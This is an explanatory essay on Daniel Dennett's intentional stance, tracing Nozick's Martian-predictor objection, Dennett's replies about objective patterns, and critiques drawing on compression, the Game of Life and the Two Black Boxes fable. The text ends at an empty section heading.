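# Dennett's Martian Predictors: What Physics-Level Prediction Misses About Beliefs and Goals

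## The theory of belief that the Martians were meant to test

The Martian predictors are a thought experiment that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) used in a 1981 essay to defend his theory of belief. Roughly, the theory holds that a creature has beliefs if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has them. The Martians are imaginary observers who can predict people's behaviour from physics alone, so they seem not to need this assumption. Whether they would miss anything by doing without it depends on the details of the theory.

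Philosophers use the word "belief" broadly. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) use it for the attitude people have whenever they regard something as true, whether that is the existence of God or the claim that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. People often explain actions by citing beliefs. For example, Sydney walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. The philosophical puzzle is what sort of fact makes such an explanation true.

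*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) begins with two rival views of what it is to have a belief. In the first, having a belief is like having a virus. Either you believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't, and if you do, your brain must be in some particular physical state. Someone who knew enough physiology could find that state even if you lied or refused to talk. In the second, having a belief is more like having style. Whether someone has style depends partly on what the judge cares about, and no brain scan would settle it.

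The virus view looks obvious in ordinary cases but not in stranger ones. A man in a bar once phoned a biologist Dennett knew to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. The biologist told him they aren't, and the man swore and hung up. Dennett thinks anyone would need to hear more of the story before accepting that the man really believed rabbits were birds.

Dennett accepts that he is both a realist and an interpretationist about belief, though most people assume they have to choose between the two views. He holds that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, but that an observer can detect it only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour, and can confirm it only by checking how well that strategy works.

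Philosophers still divide along much the same line. Representationalists think that a belief is an inner representation that helps to cause behaviour. Their opponents identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions, much like a personality trait. Just as no single inner state makes a person extraverted, perhaps none makes a person believe that it will rain. Mandelbaum and Ballarini put Dennett in this second camp. It is probably the smaller one, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) most philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representational picture. The same entry illustrates the appeal of the minority view with an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but it still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is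 worth three points.

Dennett's essay comes from a series of Oxford lectures collected in *Scientific explanation* (1981), and he reprinted it in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). It develops a position he had first set out ten years earlier. By his own account, his earlier arguments had won few converts.

### Three ways to predict a thing

The strategy at the centre of the theory is one of three that Dennett distinguishes, and he calls each of them a "stance".

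Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do by working out what it is made of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of physics. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined doing this for the entire universe, and a cook does it on a small scale when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Dennett calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that this method always works in principle, setting aside quantum indeterminacy as a minor complication. In practice there are usually far too many variables for it to work.

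A predictor who takes the design stance assumes that a thing has a certain design and will behave as designed, and ignores the physics. Dennett's example is an alarm clock. Almost anyone can glance at one and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight, or whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. Someone who wants a more detailed prediction can consider the design of the gears, still without asking what metal they are made of. The method also works for hearts, kidneys and stamens, which natural selection has designed.

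The design stance fails when a thing has stopped working as designed. If somebody pumps the alarm clock full of liquid helium, its design no longer helps predict what it will do, and the predictor has to go back to physics.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought this was slightly overstated. McCarthy (1979), in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, points out that a person can notice that a clock is running slow, allow for it and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it has gears or transistors. The predictor therefore has to return to physics only when a malfunction follows no pattern that can be detected from outside. This matters more for people than for clocks, and McCarthy adds that human failings are often predictable too. Someone may act on a false belief, for example, or stubbornly pursue a minor aim that interferes with a major one. A person can thus be well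 short of rational and still be fairly easy to predict in terms of beliefs and aims.

Prediction in those terms is the intentional stance. ("Intentional" is a technical term for states that are about something, as a belief is about the milk.) The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the idea with a chess-playing computer. The best such machines were already too complicated for their designers to predict by following the program through. A human opponent did better to work out which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of winning and whatever information the machine had about the position. The opponent assumes that the machine is working properly, as in the design stance, and also that it is well designed.

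The extra assumption adds another way for a prediction to fail. A chess computer in perfect working order may still play a bad move because of a weakness in its program, and an opponent who expected the best move will have predicted wrongly. One person can still use all three methods on the same machine. Dennett suggests the intentional stance for playing against it, the design stance for improving it, and the physical stance for repairing it.

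### Working out what something believes and wants

Dennett describes the intentional stance as a procedure for predicting behavior. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor then expects it to do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

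Dennett's 1971 paper gives a simple example. A mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and some cheese at the one on the right. Because both are in plain view, the mouse ought to believe they are there. It also ought to want food and to want to stay alive. A rational agent with those beliefs and desires goes right, so we predict that the mouse will too. Anyone can make this prediction without having studied mice.

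This account depends mostly on the meaning of "ought", which Dennett explains. For beliefs, the working rule is to credit the thing with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a crowded room could easily learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but hardly anyone forms a belief about it because hardly anyone cares. But when a man who watched somebody load a gun says he didn't know it was loaded, nobody believes him without an extraordinary story.

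The rule doesn't account for the many false beliefs people hold. Dennett answers that a false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a drinker who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is about a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett guesses that less than ten per cent of anyone's beliefs fall outside the rule, though in the same sentence he doubts that anyone could agree on a way of counting beliefs. His general point doesn't depend on the figure.

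The predictor attributes desires in a similar way, starting with basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then adding desires for whatever the agent believes to be a good means to them. Very specific desires generally need language. A diner who wants a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy has to order it, because nobody could work out that desire from behaviour alone.

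Dennett distrusts the precision of such orders. People often have to ask for something more exact than they had in mind, and they are then committed to what they asked for. He thinks that putting beliefs into words makes them more precise in the same way. This is part of his case against the virus view. Dennett regards beliefs that someone has already phrased as special cases, and perhaps a poor guide to the rest. If we look only at those, it seems obvious that beliefs are like sentences stored in the head.

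The predictor starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as evidence comes in. A perfectly rational agent would believe all of the infinitely many consequences of its beliefs, but the predictor needs only the few that matter in the situation. Sometimes the estimate drops so far that the method stops being useful. Dennett mentions an asylum attendant managing a patient who compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant no longer asks what it would be reasonable for the patient to do and relies on the patient's known pattern of response, which amounts to a form of the design stance.

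A creature's behaviour is evidence of its beliefs only if we know what it wants, and evidence of its wants only if we know what it believes. Dennett admits this circularity and says that it is no accident. In his view, the creature's survival needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well constrain which beliefs and wants we can attribute to it. McCarthy suspected that one could sometimes attribute beliefs to a thing without attributing any goals, and he compared Dennett's stricter standard to starting the number system at 2 to persuade sceptics that numbers are useful.

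Chess gives a fair idea of how much the procedure can predict. Except in "forced" positions, where one move is clearly best, nobody can say for certain what a good opponent will play. But Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering. If there are thirty legal moves, a predictor who assumes a sensible opponent can set aside four-fifths of them before considering the particular player. Similarly, in daily life, an observer may be unable to predict a stock trader's exact purchases but still be confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today.

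### The lectern

According to Dennett, a true believer is an intentional system, which he defines as "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy" (his other name for the intentional stance). For him, to believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He doesn't mention brains, language or consciousness in either definition.

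In 1971, Dennett said that his definition of intentional systems did not imply that they *really* have beliefs and desires, only that people can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing them. A chess player would make the same predictions whether he called what the computer had "beliefs" or "belief-analogues". In 1981, Dennett made the stronger claim that anything the intentional strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

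The strategy works, at least a little, on too many things. It works on mammals, birds, fish and even clams, since a clam that "believes" danger is near will keep its shell shut. It works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best, which was useful to know when protecting a water pump. Dennett concedes that the list mixes serious attributions with metaphors and perhaps frauds. He declines to sort the real believers from the rest because he thinks the job would either never end or end in an arbitrary ruling.

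Dennett himself raises the objection that his definition of a believer excludes nothing, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern is fully rational, believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there. We would predict that it will keep still, and we would be right for as long as nobody moves it. If successful prediction of this kind is enough to make the lectern a believer, then everything is a believer.

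Dennett replies that we learn nothing by taking the intentional stance toward the lectern. We already knew it would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. We could just as easily have said that it wants to travel but believes the door is locked, or that it has no desires at all, and our prediction would have been the same. Dennett's own rules for attributing beliefs and desires would not have led us to any of these stories, since a lectern has no experience to make truths available to it and no needs to give it desires. With the mouse, we used the rules to attribute beliefs and desires first, then derived a prediction from them, and the mouse could have proved us wrong by going left.

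The objection to making up beliefs after the fact holds whoever is doing the predicting. Dennett's argument also relies on comparing the intentional stance with other methods of prediction, and this part is less secure. He says that with people, animals and computers, the stance is often the only practical method and gives us predictive power we can get in no other way. That depends on who "we" are. A householder who doesn't understand machinery may find it useful to think of the thermostat as wanting the room warmer, but a heating engineer understands the mechanism and doesn't need the idea. Even very good engineers find themselves talking about what a remote-controlled space probe is trying to do, but Dennett himself points out that a critic can attribute this to the limits of human engineers.

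The same point applies to people. A Laplacean predictor, an imagined being that knows the state of every particle and computes the future from the laws of physics, would no more need the intentional stance to predict a human body than the engineer needs it to predict the thermostat. If needing the stance is what separates people from lecterns, the same woman could be a believer to her neighbours but not to a cleverer observer. Philosophers call this kind of view observer-relativity, and some of Dennett's readers thought he held it. They had reason to, since in 1971 he had made a thing's status as an intentional system depend on the methods of whoever wants to predict it. Ten years later he admitted that he had sometimes invited this reading and said he now wanted to discourage it. But his case against the lectern rests partly on what we could already predict without the intentional stance,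 and a Laplacean predictor could already predict everything people do without it.

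## The Martian argument, step by step

Dennett credits this problem to Robert Nozick, an American philosopher best known for political philosophy. Dennett uses the objection to show how powerful the intentional stance is. Just before raising it in *True Believers*, he imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Hardly anyone would expect the announcement, but once it had happened, anyone could predict dozens of its consequences. The President would confer with the Cabinet and dismiss the Secretary, reporters would write stories, and people who read editorials about those stories would write letters to the editor. Dennett says that no practical extension of physics or biology we can imagine would let anyone predict all this. Nozick's objection is about what physics could predict without that practical limit.

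### Nozick's objection

Suppose that beings far more intelligent than us arrive from Mars. They are such good physicists that they can follow Wall Street particle by particle. Where we see brokers, buildings and bids, they see subatomic particles milling about, and they can work out days in advance what ink marks will appear on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. They never have to treat anybody as believing or wanting anything. The objection then goes roughly as follows:

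1. The Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone, without the intentional stance or even the design stance.
2. People are therefore to the Martians what simple thermostats are to clever engineers.
3. If an observer can predict a thing without treating it as a believer, then it is not a believer from that observer's point of view.
4. So people are not believers from the Martians' point of view.
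5. People are believers from our own point of view.
6. So whether people are believers depends on who is observing them.

Dennett doesn't number the steps, and he leaves premise 3 unstated. He adds that, if the conclusion held, beliefs would exist only for observers who share our intellectual limitations. We would see beliefs in one another because we aren't clever enough to predict behavior without them.

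There seems to be no earlier record of the objection. Dennett says only that Nozick raised it some years before, and cites no publication. The index of Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978), which includes his 1971 paper on intentional systems, lists Nozick once, for a footnote in a chapter on dreaming. McCarthy's 1979 *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* discusses the thermostat but mentions neither Nozick nor Martians. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the story Dennett added in retelling it.

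### Dennett's reply

Dennett grants the Martians their powers and rejects premise 3. In his view, a thing doesn't stop being a believer because some observer has no need to treat it as one. His reply can also be set out in steps:

1. A thing is a believer if the intentional stance would predict its behaviour reliably and in quantity.
2. Whether the stance would do so is an objective fact, and it is the same fact for observers who never try the stance.
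3. The stance does work on people, because their behaviour contains patterns that support generalisations and predictions.
4. An observer can describe those patterns only from the intentional stance.
5. So people are believers whatever the Martians think, and Martians who did not also see people as intentional systems would be missing something objective.

The argument depends largely on separating the choice of a stance from its success. Dennett says that "the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", but that how well it would work doesn't depend on anyone's choice. He had made a similar point about the chess computer in 1971, when he wrote that a player can always refuse to take the intentional stance towards the machine, "and accept its checkmates". Refusing breaks no rule, but the machine plays just as well. A Martian could refuse and avoid checkmate, since it could compute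 the moves from the state of the machine's circuits. Even then, an observer who simply looked for the best move would usually have predicted the machine correctly.

The 1971 paper had blurred this distinction by defining intentional systems relative to whoever is predicting them. Beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, still quotes that definition when explaining Dennett's position. In the 1981 version, an observer's strategy matters only as a test. Someone has to adopt the stance to find out whether it works, but whether it would work doesn't depend on anyone adopting it.

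Dennett concludes that the Martians would miss something if they only did physics, but not if they also saw people as intentional systems. He doesn't suggest that physics leaves gaps in their predictions, which all come true, or that they are too clever to see beliefs.

The physicists Snezhko and Aranson were in the Martians' position, on a small scale, in an experiment that beim Graben describes. They floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field, and the spheres assembled into snake-like chains. When a plastic bead became the head of one chain, the snake swam around picking up loose spheres and went faster as it grew. Standard physics fully explains the snakes, but Aranson still joked that the creature had a very bad temper. Beim Graben takes this to show that knowing the physics doesn't stop anyone from using the intentional stance. That seems right, though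 the snake hardly counts as a believer, because calling it hungry tells us little more than that it will pick up more spheres.

If rejecting premise 3 lets people remain believers although the Martians don't need the intentional stance, then a thermostat doesn't lose its beliefs just because engineers don't need the stance either. Dennett accepts this. He is willing, half in jest, to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, and he says there is "no magic moment" in the transition from thermostats to systems that really represent the world around them. People differ from thermostats in how much the stance can predict about them. Rejecting premise 3 also loses Dennett part of his case against the lectern, so he has to rely on the complaint that we made up its beliefs to fit its behavior.

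Steps 1 to 3 are enough to answer Nozick. Step 4, the claim that the patterns can be described only from the intentional stance, supports the further conclusion that the Martians would be missing something. If some other description captured the same patterns, people would still be believers, but Martians who used that description might have nothing left to discover. Dennett tells two stories to make the whole reply convincing.

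### Five hundred shares of General Motors

In the first story, the Martians watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he places the order. Dennett says they may still have failed to see a real pattern. Indefinitely many other movements of the fingers and vocal cords, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market.

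Very little of a telephone call matters to the market. The person who answers needs to know which shares to buy or sell, and how many. It makes no difference whether the broker dialled with his left hand or had a cold. Two calls that sound very different can therefore have the same effect, and two that sound nearly identical can have different effects if one is for 500 shares and the other for 900. To group calls by their effect, we need to know what each broker ordered, since grouping them by physical resemblance would put many in the wrong groups.

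A Martian could compute what would have followed from one after another of these alternative calls and compile a very long list of movements and their results. The pattern Dennett means is what the movements on that list have in common, and a Martian who only computed individual cases wouldn't have found it.

The results would not be physically identical either, because each call would leave the particles of Wall Street in a slightly different arrangement. Dennett allows for this by saying that the different ways of ordering would have "just about the same effect". But they have the same effect only if we describe the outcome in terms of shares and prices. A Martian interested solely in particles would see different causes leading to different effects, and might not agree that anything had stayed the same.

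Dennett compares this to the spark plugs in a car engine. A mechanic can screw various devices into the spark plug sockets without affecting how the engine runs, and Dennett says that a person who doesn't realise this hasn't understood what an internal combustion engine is. Someone might calculate the path of every atom in one particular engine and still not know that a different plug would work. Most people would agree that this person was ignorant of a fact about engines, and nobody would say that the fact depended on the observer. Dennett thinks that society has sockets too, and that the many ways of ordering 500 shares all fit the same one.

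The spark plug comparison shows less than Dennett needs, however. We understand spark plugs from the design stance, by knowing what they are for. If the broker's call were like a spark plug in every respect, the Martians could learn what they were missing by studying how a stock exchange works, without attributing a belief to anyone. The argument involves belief only because Dennett adds that society also has "pivot points", where what people do depends on whether they have a certain belief or desire, and not on their countless other similarities and differences. Suppose a rumour spreads that General Motors is about to fail. Shareholders who believe it will tend to sell, whatever their age and wherever they heard it, while those who don't will tend to keep their shares.

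### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

The second story is a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who watch the same events and each other. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. She answers, greets someone as "dear", and asks whether he is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner. Then she tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully.

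The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metallic vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two human beings will get out, one of them holding a paper bag containing a bottle of alcoholic fluid. The Earthling presumably words it this way so that the Martian can check it. The Martian makes the same prediction. Dennett calls the Earthling's prediction a bit risky but a good bet, and it comes true.

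The Earthling uses far less information than the Martian. He has heard one side of a short conversation and knows some ordinary things about people, such as that a man who has told his wife he is bringing a guest home will generally try to do it. He doesn't know where the caller is, what route he will take or which shop he will stop at. The Martian has to know all of this and a great deal more. For example, the car slows down at an intersection five miles from the house, avoiding a collision with another vehicle whose path the Martian has laboriously calculated over some hundreds of metres. The Martian must also work out that the person who gets out of the car to fetch the bottle will get back in.

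The Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian. In the Martian's calculation, the car reaches the drive only because thousands of separate events happen as they do, and the Earthling knows about almost none of them. He seems to have picked the right outcome from an enormous number of possible ones without any basis for choosing it. Dennett compares this to the story that opens his essay, in which a servant meets Death in the market at Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death already had an appointment with him.

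The Earthling can ignore the intersection because the driver will deal with it. If another car comes towards him, he will brake, and if the first shop has no wine, he will probably try a second. He wants to get home with the boss and the bottle, and he corrects for whatever gets in the way, so most of the disturbances that the Martian has to calculate don't change where the car ends up. Dennett says that such patterns impose themselves on human affairs "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", and absorb physical variations that might as well be random. He thinks this is why fatalists are almost right. But unlike the servant, who reaches Samarra in spite of his own efforts, Mrs Gardner's guest reaches dinner because the driver works to get him there.

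The Martian's prediction is still more reliable than the Earthling's, because if the car were going to crash, the Martian would know and the Earthling would be wrong. The story adds to the one about the broker by showing how much an observer can leave out and still usually be right. It is less clear that beliefs in particular make this possible. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, point out that Dennett seems to let his Martian reason only forwards, from causes to effects, and that such a Martian would be equally puzzled by someone who could tell where a rolling rock would end up.

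### The flaw Dennett admits

Dennett expects readers to have noticed a serious flaw in the contest. To compete against the Earthling, the Martian has to treat him as an intelligent being who can make a bet, believes the prediction he has just made and wants to win. If the Martian can see beliefs and desires in this Earthling, it is hard to understand how he could fail to see them in Mrs Gardner.

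Dennett suggests a repair in which the Earthling has learned to speak Martian, which Martians transmit by modulating X-rays, and has disguised himself as a Martian. The Martians are brilliant but prejudiced in favour of their own species, so they take him for an intelligent being without suspecting that other humans are intelligent too. Beim Graben calls this a kind of Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. The two are similar, but this test reveals more about the judge than about the Earthling, because the Martian would credit him with beliefs only while he wore the disguise, even though his behaviour was the same without it.

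When Dennett gave the lecture in Oxford, a member of the audience objected that the repaired story still didn't work. The Martian could include the Earthling in his physical calculations. He would then have predicted the exact pattern of X-rays by which the Earthling announced his prediction, so the announcement would not surprise him.

In a note to the published essay, Dennett agrees that the Martian could do this but thinks the Martian would still be baffled. As the Martian wrote out his results, the Earthling's prediction would appear one Martian word at a time, as if on a Ouija board. He would know in advance that this piece of machinery was going to produce that sentence, but not how it had managed to produce a *true* one without access to the events he had needed to study.

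Dennett's answer is only partly successful, because it works better for a long run of predictions than for a single one. The Martian can trace the Earthling's sentence back through Mrs Gardner's voice and the telephone line to the man who rang her, and the car's arrival back to the same man. He therefore has a physical explanation of why the sentence and the arrival match on this occasion. The matches would start to look mysterious if they kept happening, with different callers and errands, and he had to explain each one from scratch.

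It also depends on the Martian reading the X-rays as a sentence. In physical terms they are only a sequence of modulations, which are neither true nor false, so a Martian who confined himself to physics would find nothing baffling. To be puzzled that the Earthling is right, he must already take the Earthling to be making a claim about a car, which is to treat him as an intentional system. The disguise therefore only explains why the Martian treats one human this way and not the rest, and the feature that Dennett called a flaw remains.

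### Taking the stance towards oneself

Dennett worries that the disguise may distract from the story's moral, which is that nobody can avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and their fellow intelligent beings. He credits the English philosopher Stuart Hampshire with making this point powerfully. A person can take the physical stance towards anyone, including herself, but she must still see herself as an agent with beliefs and aims, and must see others that way too if she wants to learn what they know.

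Dennett applies this to the Martians: "If they observe, theorize, predict, communicate, they view themselves as intentional systems." They might fail to recognise that humans have beliefs, but they couldn't lack the concept of belief. In another note, he allows that there might be marvellous and invulnerable entities with no use for observing, predicting or communicating, but he can't see why we would call them intelligent.

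Predicting things may not require a view of oneself. A weather-forecasting program can predict rain without representing itself as believing that it will rain. Dennett's claim is more plausible for a being that argues about its predictions or bets on them. To admit that it was wrong yesterday, such a being has to think of yesterday's prediction as something it believed. The Martian in the contest makes bets, so the claim probably holds for him. It may not hold for every being that could compute the future from physics, which is all the Laplacean predictor in Nozick's objection needs to do.

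Dennett's answer to Nozick doesn't depend on this claim. He holds that people are believers because the intentional stance would work on them, and it would work equally well if the Martians had never thought about themselves at all. He tells the story of the broker without mentioning how the Martians see themselves. The claim also wouldn't be enough on its own, because even if every intelligent being had to think of itself as having beliefs, they might all be under the same unavoidable illusion. The reason to doubt that they are is how well the stance predicts, which is a matter of evidence.

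The claim does help against the suggestion that we see beliefs in people only because our minds are limited. The Martians don't share our limitations, and if Dennett is right, they still have to think of themselves as believers. The claim also helps with McGregor and Chrisley's complaint that Dennett argues in a circle, explaining the intentional stance in terms of belief and desire and then belief in terms of the intentional stance. A Martian who understood neither belief nor the intentional stance could not use one to learn the other, and we would have trouble telling him what he was missing. But if he already thinks of himself as having beliefs, we can tell him that people have them too, and he can test this by trying to predict Mrs Gardner's husband as he would predict another Martian.

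## Whether the missed patterns are real, and whether only the intentional stance reveals them

Dennett claims that the patterns the Martians would miss are objective, and that they can be described from the intentional stance "and only from that stance". In 1981 he didn't explain what makes a pattern real, but he supplied a test ten years later.

### Nine hundred dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains the test with a picture of 900 black and white dots. There are ten rows of ninety, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black squares. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". His computer printed six versions with different proportions of random errors. The squares are obvious in the cleanest version, but in the worst nobody could tell that there had ever been any.

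You could send one of these pictures by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), or by giving the rule and its exceptions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the full listing. Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

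Dennett doesn't work out the lengths, but we can do so with information theory. Suppose each dot has the same chance *p* of coming out the wrong colour, independently of the others. Recording which dots are wrong then takes, on average, at least 900 × H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). A good code gets very close to this minimum.

| Chance of error | Expected number of wrong dots | Bits needed to record them | Bits left over for stating the rule |
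|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

At 25% noise, the pattern is still real if the sender can state the rule in fewer than 170 bits, which isn't hard. At 50% noise, sending the rule only makes the message longer. Dennett accepts that the picture then has no pattern, even though the same program made it.

The 25% case also shows why it matters that nobody has to find the shorter description. The obvious way to list exceptions is to give the position of each wrong dot, which takes nearly ten bits per dot, or about 2,200 bits for 225 dots. Someone who tried only this method would conclude that the picture was random. But a better code needs only 730 bits, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

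This test supports Dennett's claim that the patterns are objective, because it compares descriptions without reference to observers. It also gives him a better answer to the lectern objection. "It stays where it is" already describes everything the lectern does. Adding a belief about the centre of the civilised world makes the description longer but no more accurate, whether a householder, an engineer or a Martian uses it.

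### A chess player made of dots

A still picture has no physics to compute, so Dennett moves on to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of squares that are each on or off, and one law determines their states at each tick. A square with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A square with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, and in every other case the square will be off. Anyone who knows the state of the grid can calculate its whole future without error, as a Laplacean predictor would, using only a pencil.

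Some arrangements of squares hold together and travel across the grid. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of them, and it could play chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about ten trillion squares. If each were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and from far enough away to see it all, the machine would look like a hazy glow. But an observer who guessed that it was playing chess, and knew which arrangements stood for which moves, could predict what would appear on the grid next by looking for a good move. Dennett compares working out white's best move in your head with calculating a few trillion squares through a few hundred thousand generations. Unlike the calculation, which never fails, the chess prediction can fail because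 the program may play badly or stray debris may drift in and break the machine.

The compression test doesn't settle everything here, because the starting grid and the law together already describe the game without error, and far more briefly than a list of every square at every tick. The Martians have the same kind of compressed description of our world. They lack one that is much shorter still, takes little effort to use, and also covers other machines that play chess. A Martian with unlimited computing power wouldn't care about the effort, but he could perfectly calculate the futures of two quite different arrangements of squares without finding out that both were chess players.

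### A rock and a blob

It is harder to show that these patterns are visible only from the intentional stance. Dennett's example of Mrs Gardner's telephone call was meant to illustrate this, but McGregor and Chrisley think it fails, and they offer a rolling rock as a counterexample. Their Earthling looks at a rugged slope with a line painted across it halfway down. He sees nothing the rock could get stuck on, so he predicts that it will reach the bottom and must cross the line on the way. The Martian had to calculate the rock's exact path, and the Earthling's success puzzles him as it did with the telephone call.

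Nobody thinks the rock wants to reach the bottom. So if the Martian is as baffled by the rock as he is by the dinner guest, his bafflement shows only that ignoring detail can be useful, not that the useful description has to be about beliefs. I think this objection to the contest succeeds.

One fix is to let the Martian reason backwards from where things end up, and ask whether he would still miss anything. McGregor and Chrisley explore this with an imaginary "ultra-scientist", who understands physical behaviour but has no notion of a mind. She studies a blob one centimetre across. Near it, a machine rolls a ball down a rugged surface and into one of two chutes. In more than 90 per cent of trials, the blob ends up under the chute that the ball comes out of. Because the blob's speed is limited, she can infer from where it will finish which side it must be on after three seconds. For all she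 knows, something like magnetism is pulling it towards the ball.

She then changes the experiment by using a magnetic field to send the ball down the other chute after it has been released and a lead-lined box has closed around it. Nothing she does inside the box can affect the blob, so she predicts that it will go to the chute where the ball would normally have come out, and in the story it does. Her new rule is that the blob does whatever would bring it to the ball if things were as they usually are. This is very close to the rule we use for people with false beliefs, who do what would get them what they want if they were right. She reached her rule using only physics and some knowledge of what can affect what.

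Whether this refutes Dennett depends on what counts as taking the intentional stance. If an observer has to start with the concept of belief, then the ultra-scientist has found the pattern without taking the stance. If reasoning in this way is enough, whatever words she uses, then she has taken the stance without realising it. McGregor and Chrisley allow that she may have the concept implicitly. Dennett can keep his claim by choosing the looser standard, but this makes the claim almost trivial, because finding the pattern would itself count as taking the stance.

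The blob also bears on McGregor and Chrisley's charge that Dennett argues in a circle. They say that defining a method by its concepts is fine when the concepts are already well established, but that such a definition can't explain which features of a physical system make those concepts useful. At worst, they say, it leaves Dennett with "a dualism from which there is no recovery". They avoid the circle by describing the blob's behaviour in physical terms before asking whether it calls for something like a belief. However, the blob has only one goal, and their argument yields only something that resembles a belief.

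### Two black boxes

The same question arises about a Martian who simulates one variation after another of the stockbroker's call. Could he discover what the calls with the same effect had in common without thinking about what anybody believed or meant? Dennett later wrote a fable about scientists in almost this position. He first told it in 1990, in response to a talk by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, and he also meant it as a reply to readers who thought the patterns in his 1991 paper had no causal power.

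Dennett (1992) tells the fable at length in *Two Black Boxes*. A copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has red, green and amber lights. Scientists find that pressing *a* makes the red light flash and pressing *b* makes the green light flash. The amber light never seems to flash. The scientists assume that each button sends its own kind of pulse, but when they tap the wire, they find that every press sends a different string of 10,000 bits.

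They open box B and find an ordinary supercomputer. They can trace, step by step, how any string leads to a red or a green flash. But when they change even one bit of a string, the amber light nearly always comes on. They conclude that some strings produce red, some produce green and vastly more produce amber, but they can't tell which light a new string will produce without working through everything box B would do with it. Box A contains another supercomputer, with a different program, and a clock that ensures it almost never sends the same string twice. About once in a billion presses, the wrong light flashes.

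Eventually the two programmers who built the boxes arrive. Al had filled box A with facts on subjects from baseball to biology, and a program for drawing conclusions from them. Bo, who is Swedish, had done the same with box B in a different computer language. When somebody presses *a*, box A picks something it "believes", translates it into English and sends it in a standard code for letters. Box B translates the sentence into its own language, checks it against its own store of facts, and flashes red if it "agrees". Pressing *b* sends a sentence that box A counts as false. The amber light means the string isn't a proper English sentence, which is why tampering sets it off.

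After this, anyone can write a red string, such as "Whales don't fly", or a green one, such as "New York is the capital of Spain". Some philosophers in the fable object that red can't be quite the same as truth, because Al and Bo got a few facts wrong. A better definition of a red string might be a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes". But nobody finds an adequate description that doesn't mention truth, belief or something similar.

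Dennett thinks that all the red strings must share some "utterly inscrutable" property of the bits themselves, since box B is only a machine responding to bits. But he argues that describing this property would be no substitute for the description in terms of meaning, which is compact and lets us produce new examples. This is weaker than the claim he made in 1981, because it allows that the patterns can be described in another way, though only at enormous length.

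The fable suggests that the Martian who simulated the broker's calls could go on calculating for ever without needing to know what the calls had in common. In a blog post, *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, jacktlab adds a character who can predict the colour of new strings with 95 per cent accuracy, and asks whether he understands the boxes. He might be working through every circuit on paper, in which case he understands them no better than the scientists do. But no human being could do so much calculation, so we would assume he had understood something. We couldn't assume this about a Martian, who could do the calculation and would predict just as well if he had missed the pattern completely.

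If the Martian wanted a short rule for sorting calls, he would probably have to learn which sounds make up words, which words name companies and which differences between sentences affect what people do. By then he would have a theory of what the broker was asking for, whatever he chose to call it. The fable makes this plausible without proving it. Dennett says much the same moral applies to colours and speech sounds, since it is very hard to state what all the sounds people hear as an "r" have in common physically. So a pattern may be very hard to describe in physical terms and still not be a pattern of belief.

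### One explanation for many mechanisms

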